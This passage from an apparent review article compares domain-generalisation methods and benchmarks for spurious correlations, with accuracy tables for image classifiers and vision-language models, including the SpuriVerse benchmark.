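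| IGA | 80.9 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 95.1 | 0 | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 0 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 | −1 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| V-REx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
| ERDG | 80.5 | 63.0 | 41.3 | 95.5 | −2 | 31.6 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 0 |
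| DANN | 81.1 | 62.9 | 39.5 | 94.9 | −2 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 | −3 |
| MTL | 81.2 | 62.9 | 38.9 | 95.0 | −2 | 29.3 | 87.0 | 70.6 | 0 |
| Mixup | 79.8 | 63.3 | 39.8 | 94.6 | −2 | 27.6 | 87.5 | 72.5 | −1 |
| ANDMask | 79.5 | 62.0 | 39.8 | 95.3 | −2 | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 | −2 |
| ARM | 81.0 | 63.2 | 39.4 | 93.5 | −3 | 34.6 | 86.6 | 67.3 | 0 |
| MLDG | 73.0 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 91.2 | −4 | 32.7 | 85.4 | 66.6 | −1 |

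During training, RSC hides the features that a network relies on most, and SagNet reduces the network's reliance on style. IGA and ANDMask compare gradients across domains, while ERDG removes domain information from the features. MTL and ARM adapt the predictor to each domain, Mixup blends training images, and MLDG simulates a shift during training.

No method scored above ERM on both correlation shift and diversity shift. V-REx and group DRO beat ERM on correlation shift but scored below it on diversity shift, while RSC, MMD and SagNet did the opposite. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test every method on data with each kind of shift, and leave open whether any algorithm can do well on both.

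### How much the ranking scores show

The advantage of V-REx and group DRO comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, neither differed from ERM by more than ERM's standard error. Without Colored MNIST, no method would have a positive score for correlation shift.

Even on Colored MNIST, a higher score does not necessarily mean that a method relies less on colour. MMD gets a point for its 50.7% accuracy, which is 21 percentage points above ERM but no better than guessing. Its standard error was only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for IRM, as one would expect if MMD gave nearly every image the same label. Group DRO gets a point for 32.5%, about the score of a network that follows colour and memorises the noisy training labels. Only IRM and V-REx clearly learned to use shape, with settings chosen on the test domain.

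IRM's 30-point lead over ERM on Colored MNIST disappeared on photographs. IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM on CelebA and 1.2 points ahead on NICO, where ERM's standard error was 1.6. Ye and colleagues link this to Rosenfeld and colleagues' result that IRM may not improve on ERM when the test data differ too much from the training data. The photographs' near-exact labels may also matter, since they leave less for IRM to correct.

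The diversity scores have a different weakness, which is that a small gain over ERM can count as much as a large loss. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to 0.0, so CORAL and SagNet each gain a point for being 0.1 percentage points more accurate. MMD scores +2 because it gains three points for improvements of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, and loses only one for being 4.3 percentage points worse on Terra Incognita. Its average accuracy over the four datasets is 69.7%, below ERM's 70.5%. RSC's average of 71.1% is better evidence of an improvement over ERM.

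Chance also affects these scores a lot. If a method were exactly as good and as variable as ERM, its mean over three searches would fall outside ERM's standard error about 55% of the time, assuming normally distributed results. Among 15 such methods, about two would score above zero on both shifts by luck, on average. The table is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off between handling one shift and handling the other. The methods' average scores, −1.0 for diversity and −0.7 for correlation, suggest that they were slightly worse than ERM overall.

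A method from Li and colleagues beats ERM under correlation shift but not under covariate shift. It trains a network to predict an image's domain from the image and its label, which brings out features, such as colour, whose link with the label varies between domains. It then pairs each training image with one that has similar features of this kind but a different label, and pairs the validation images in the same way. Without using the test domain, ERM trained and validated on these pairs scored 69.7% on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, compared with 10.0% for plain ERM. Its average on CelebA-HB rose from 52.0% to 66.1%. On PACS and Office-Home, which mainly test covariate shift, it scored less than a point below plain ERM.

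### Experiments that vary one shift at a time

PACS and CelebA differ in subject, number of classes and image quality as well as in the type of shift. Wiles and colleagues avoided this confounding by creating different shifts within the same dataset. They trained over 85,000 models, using 19 methods on six datasets, and tested them under spurious correlations, with attribute values that were rare in training, and with values that were absent from training.

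For spurious correlations, the best approach was to train a generative model, CycleGAN, to change an image's nuisance attribute and nothing else. If the model turns red squares into blue ones, for example, colour stops predicting shape. For rare attribute values, pretraining on ImageNet worked best. For unseen values, pretraining and simple augmentation such as random cropping did well. Methods designed for domain generalisation helped in some cases, DANN most often, but were rarely much better than augmentation.

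CycleGAN needs the nuisance attribute to be recorded for the training images, and an ordinary domain label may not provide it. Augmentation also depends on knowing what will change. Randomly altering colours was essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on the stained tissue images of Camelyon17. Swapping the label and the nuisance attribute can also change the result. On one synthetic dataset, every method recognised colour perfectly in unseen shapes, but recognising shape in unseen colours was harder.

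Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, extended this design to combinations of shifts. They took five datasets with recorded attributes and chose three nuisance attributes in each. Applying each of the three shifts to each attribute gives nine single shifts. Applying different shifts to different attributes adds 18 pairs and six triples, making 33 cases per dataset. They evaluated 26 methods and trained over 100,000 models. Where a case included a spurious correlation, 1% of the training examples went against it. The test sets contained every combination of attribute values equally often.

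Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, followed by unseen values and then rare ones. It was harder than rare and unseen values combined, and adding either one to spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy further. This could be partly a floor effect. A network that predicts shape entirely from colour already scores no better than guessing on a balanced test set, so another shift can't lower its accuracy much.

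The table gives average accuracies for some of the methods. The natural datasets are iWildCam (wildlife cameras), fMoW (satellite images) and Camelyon17.

| Method | Controlled, no pretraining | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 64.4% |
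| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 57.9% |

Pretraining adds 19 points to the plain network on the controlled datasets, and the best augmentation adds 9 points without pretraining. Group DRO adds 1 point and IRM subtracts 3.

Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the others, which seems to contradict the split in Ye and colleagues' table. The datasets explain much of the difference. The controlled test sets remove the spurious link without reversing it, and the training labels contain no noise that colour could predict, so better recognition of shape helps under every shift. On Colored MNIST, a method has to give up training accuracy to succeed, and neither augmentation nor better vision makes it do that.

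### Can these benchmarks detect a spurious feature?

Networks that are more accurate on the training distribution are often more accurate on shifted data too. Miller and colleagues called this pattern "accuracy on the line", and Baek, Jiang and colleagues describe it in *Agreement-on-the-Line* as a useful guide for choosing models. But if networks got their training accuracy from a feature that fails at test time, the more accurate ones should be less accurate on shifted data.

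Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line, so they argue that success on those datasets is not evidence of robustness to spurious correlations.

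A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network recognises the object correctly with probability $a$, but on a random fraction $q$ of images it follows the background instead. The background indicates the right label with probability $b_{\text{train}}$ in training and $b_{\text{test}}$ at test. Then

$$A_{\text{train}}=(1-q)\,a+q\,b_{\text{train}},\qquad A_{\text{test}}=(1-q)\,a+q\,b_{\text{test}}$$

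Relying more on the background raises training accuracy and lowers test accuracy only if

$$b_{\text{test}}<a<b_{\text{train}}$$

Suppose $a = 0.85$ and $b_{\text{train}} = 0.95$. If the link only weakens to 0.90 at test, networks that use the background more will score higher in both domains. If it weakens to 0.80, a network that relies entirely on the background will score only 5 points lower at test than one that ignores it, a gap that ordinary differences in how well networks recognise objects can easily hide. If the link reverses to 0.05, the gap is 80 points. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, that the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to noise.

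Colored MNIST meets the condition when the reversed domain is held out, with values of 0.10, 0.75 and 0.85. PACS doesn't meet it, because its styles hardly predict the class.

One reply is that PACS was never a good test of spurious correlations and need not be one. A benchmark on which accuracy rises in both domains can still measure how well networks recognise objects in new styles, and Ye and colleagues already class PACS as a diversity-shift dataset. On this view, the criticism applies to researchers who cite PACS scores as evidence about shortcuts.

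Another reply is that the benchmarks reflect reality, and that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their method, OODSelect, searches a test set for images on which networks with higher training-domain accuracy do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test images. An average over the whole test set can therefore hide the harm that a spurious correlation does on a large group of images.

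A search for images with this pattern will find some by chance, so small subsets are weak evidence. The result is more convincing when a subset is large, its images share a recognisable feature, and the pattern also holds for networks that were not used in the search.

A downward trend does not prove that a network uses a shortcut either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. To find out whether a network uses the background, a tester still has to change the background and see whether the prediction changes.

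Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break a correlation without an experimenter choosing how. Using them would avoid the complaint that the reversal in Colored MNIST is artificial, but they are hard to find and nobody controls their size.

### Large pretrained models

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says researchers tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. The assumption has held up well for changes of style. Li and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the features of two large image models, CLIP and EVA. The table compares these classifiers with a fully trained ResNet-50, averaging over the held-out domains.

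| Model | PACS | Office-Home | Colored MNIST | CelebA-HB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, tested on its training domains | 96.3% | 80.4% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 66.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 98.4% | 88.3% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| EVA, one billion parameters | 98.7% | 90.7% | 51.3% | 53.6% |

On PACS and Office-Home, the large models do better on an unseen style than the ResNet-50 does on familiar ones. This may be partly because they had already seen sketches and clip art, since models of this kind train on huge collections of internet images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) raises a similar concern about ordinary supervised pretraining. It recommends using self-supervised pretraining or none, and testing on several domains.

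Li and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models do not solve correlation shift, but their figures do not show that the models' features are inadequate. On Colored MNIST, CLIP scores 52.5%, close to the 53.3% that a perfect learner trained by ERM would average. The same probably applies to CelebA-HB, where the ResNet-50's 83.6% on its training domains suggests similar label noise.

These results show that better features do not change which rule best fits the training data. One could test the features themselves by fitting the linear classifier to data in which colour and label are unrelated, as in last-layer retraining.

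A model that never trains on the biased data cannot learn the shortcut in it. Jeon and colleagues tested CLIP and several vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, by giving them images and the possible labels but no training examples. When a shift included a spurious correlation, these models did better than most of the pretrained networks that had trained on the biased images. When the shift involved only rare or unseen attribute values, most of the trained networks did better.

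The models did much worse on the natural datasets, averaging 24% to 45%, compared with 62% for a pretrained ResNet-18. Accuracy could also vary greatly with the wording of the prompt, from 49% to 86% for the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 on one synthetic dataset.

Newer methods for smaller networks use large models to break the link between object and background. Yadav and colleagues cut the object out of each training image, use an image generator to place it on four new backgrounds, and train a ResNet-50 to represent all the versions similarly. They then train the classifier with group DRO, treating each combination of class and background as a group.

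| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | NICO++ subset, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The new method clearly leads the others here only on MetaShift, another collection of photographs grouped by context. On Waterbirds, several methods are within a point of each other, so that benchmark can no longer separate the best ones.

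Group DRO's 21-point gain over ERM on Waterbirds differs sharply from its results in Ye and colleagues' comparison, where its groups were the training domains. On Waterbirds, the groups are based on labels for both the bird and the background. All three methods in the table that improve on ERM use such labels for training or validation, and the new method also assumes that the background should be ignored.

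### SpuriVerse

A vision-language model answers questions about almost anything, so testing it on one chosen attribute would miss most of its possible shortcuts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from actual mistakes instead:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o proposed misleading features that could explain the errors, and human reviewers accepted 194 cases. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain although the sun is shining.
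3. For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all of them.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present.

The benchmark consists of the 124 original questions and the 1,240 generated images with the misleading feature. The table gives the accuracy of some of the 15 models tested, along with their accuracy on ordinary questions from the same sources.

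| Model | Original questions | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original questions, but those questions were chosen because GPT-4o had got them wrong. Its own score is therefore not very informative, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated images are a better test because they are new, but with only ten pictures in each set, the 30-point threshold is loose. A model that was right half the time regardless of the feature would meet it by luck 13% of the time, and a case tested on three such models would have about a one-in-three chance of getting through.

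The models are also from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems. But they show that models with very broad training could still rely on a misleading cue. Telling GPT-4o to look out for spurious features raised its score on the generated images from 43% to 58%, while asking it to reason step by step raised it to only 48%.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. After training on generated images for some of the cases, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 35% to 78% on original questions about cases it had not seen, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%. With ordinary questions mixed into the training set, it scored 65% on the original questions and 74% on the ordinary ones.

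Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene, and that some of its ordinary accuracy had previously come from shortcuts. The model could also have learned to avoid obvious answers, since the most obvious answer was usually wrong in the fine-tuning data, much as a network can learn "not colour" on coloured digits. Testing it on the generated pictures without the misleading feature could help to decide between these explanations. It should do well on them if it learned to examine the whole scene, and badly if it learned to avoid obvious answers.
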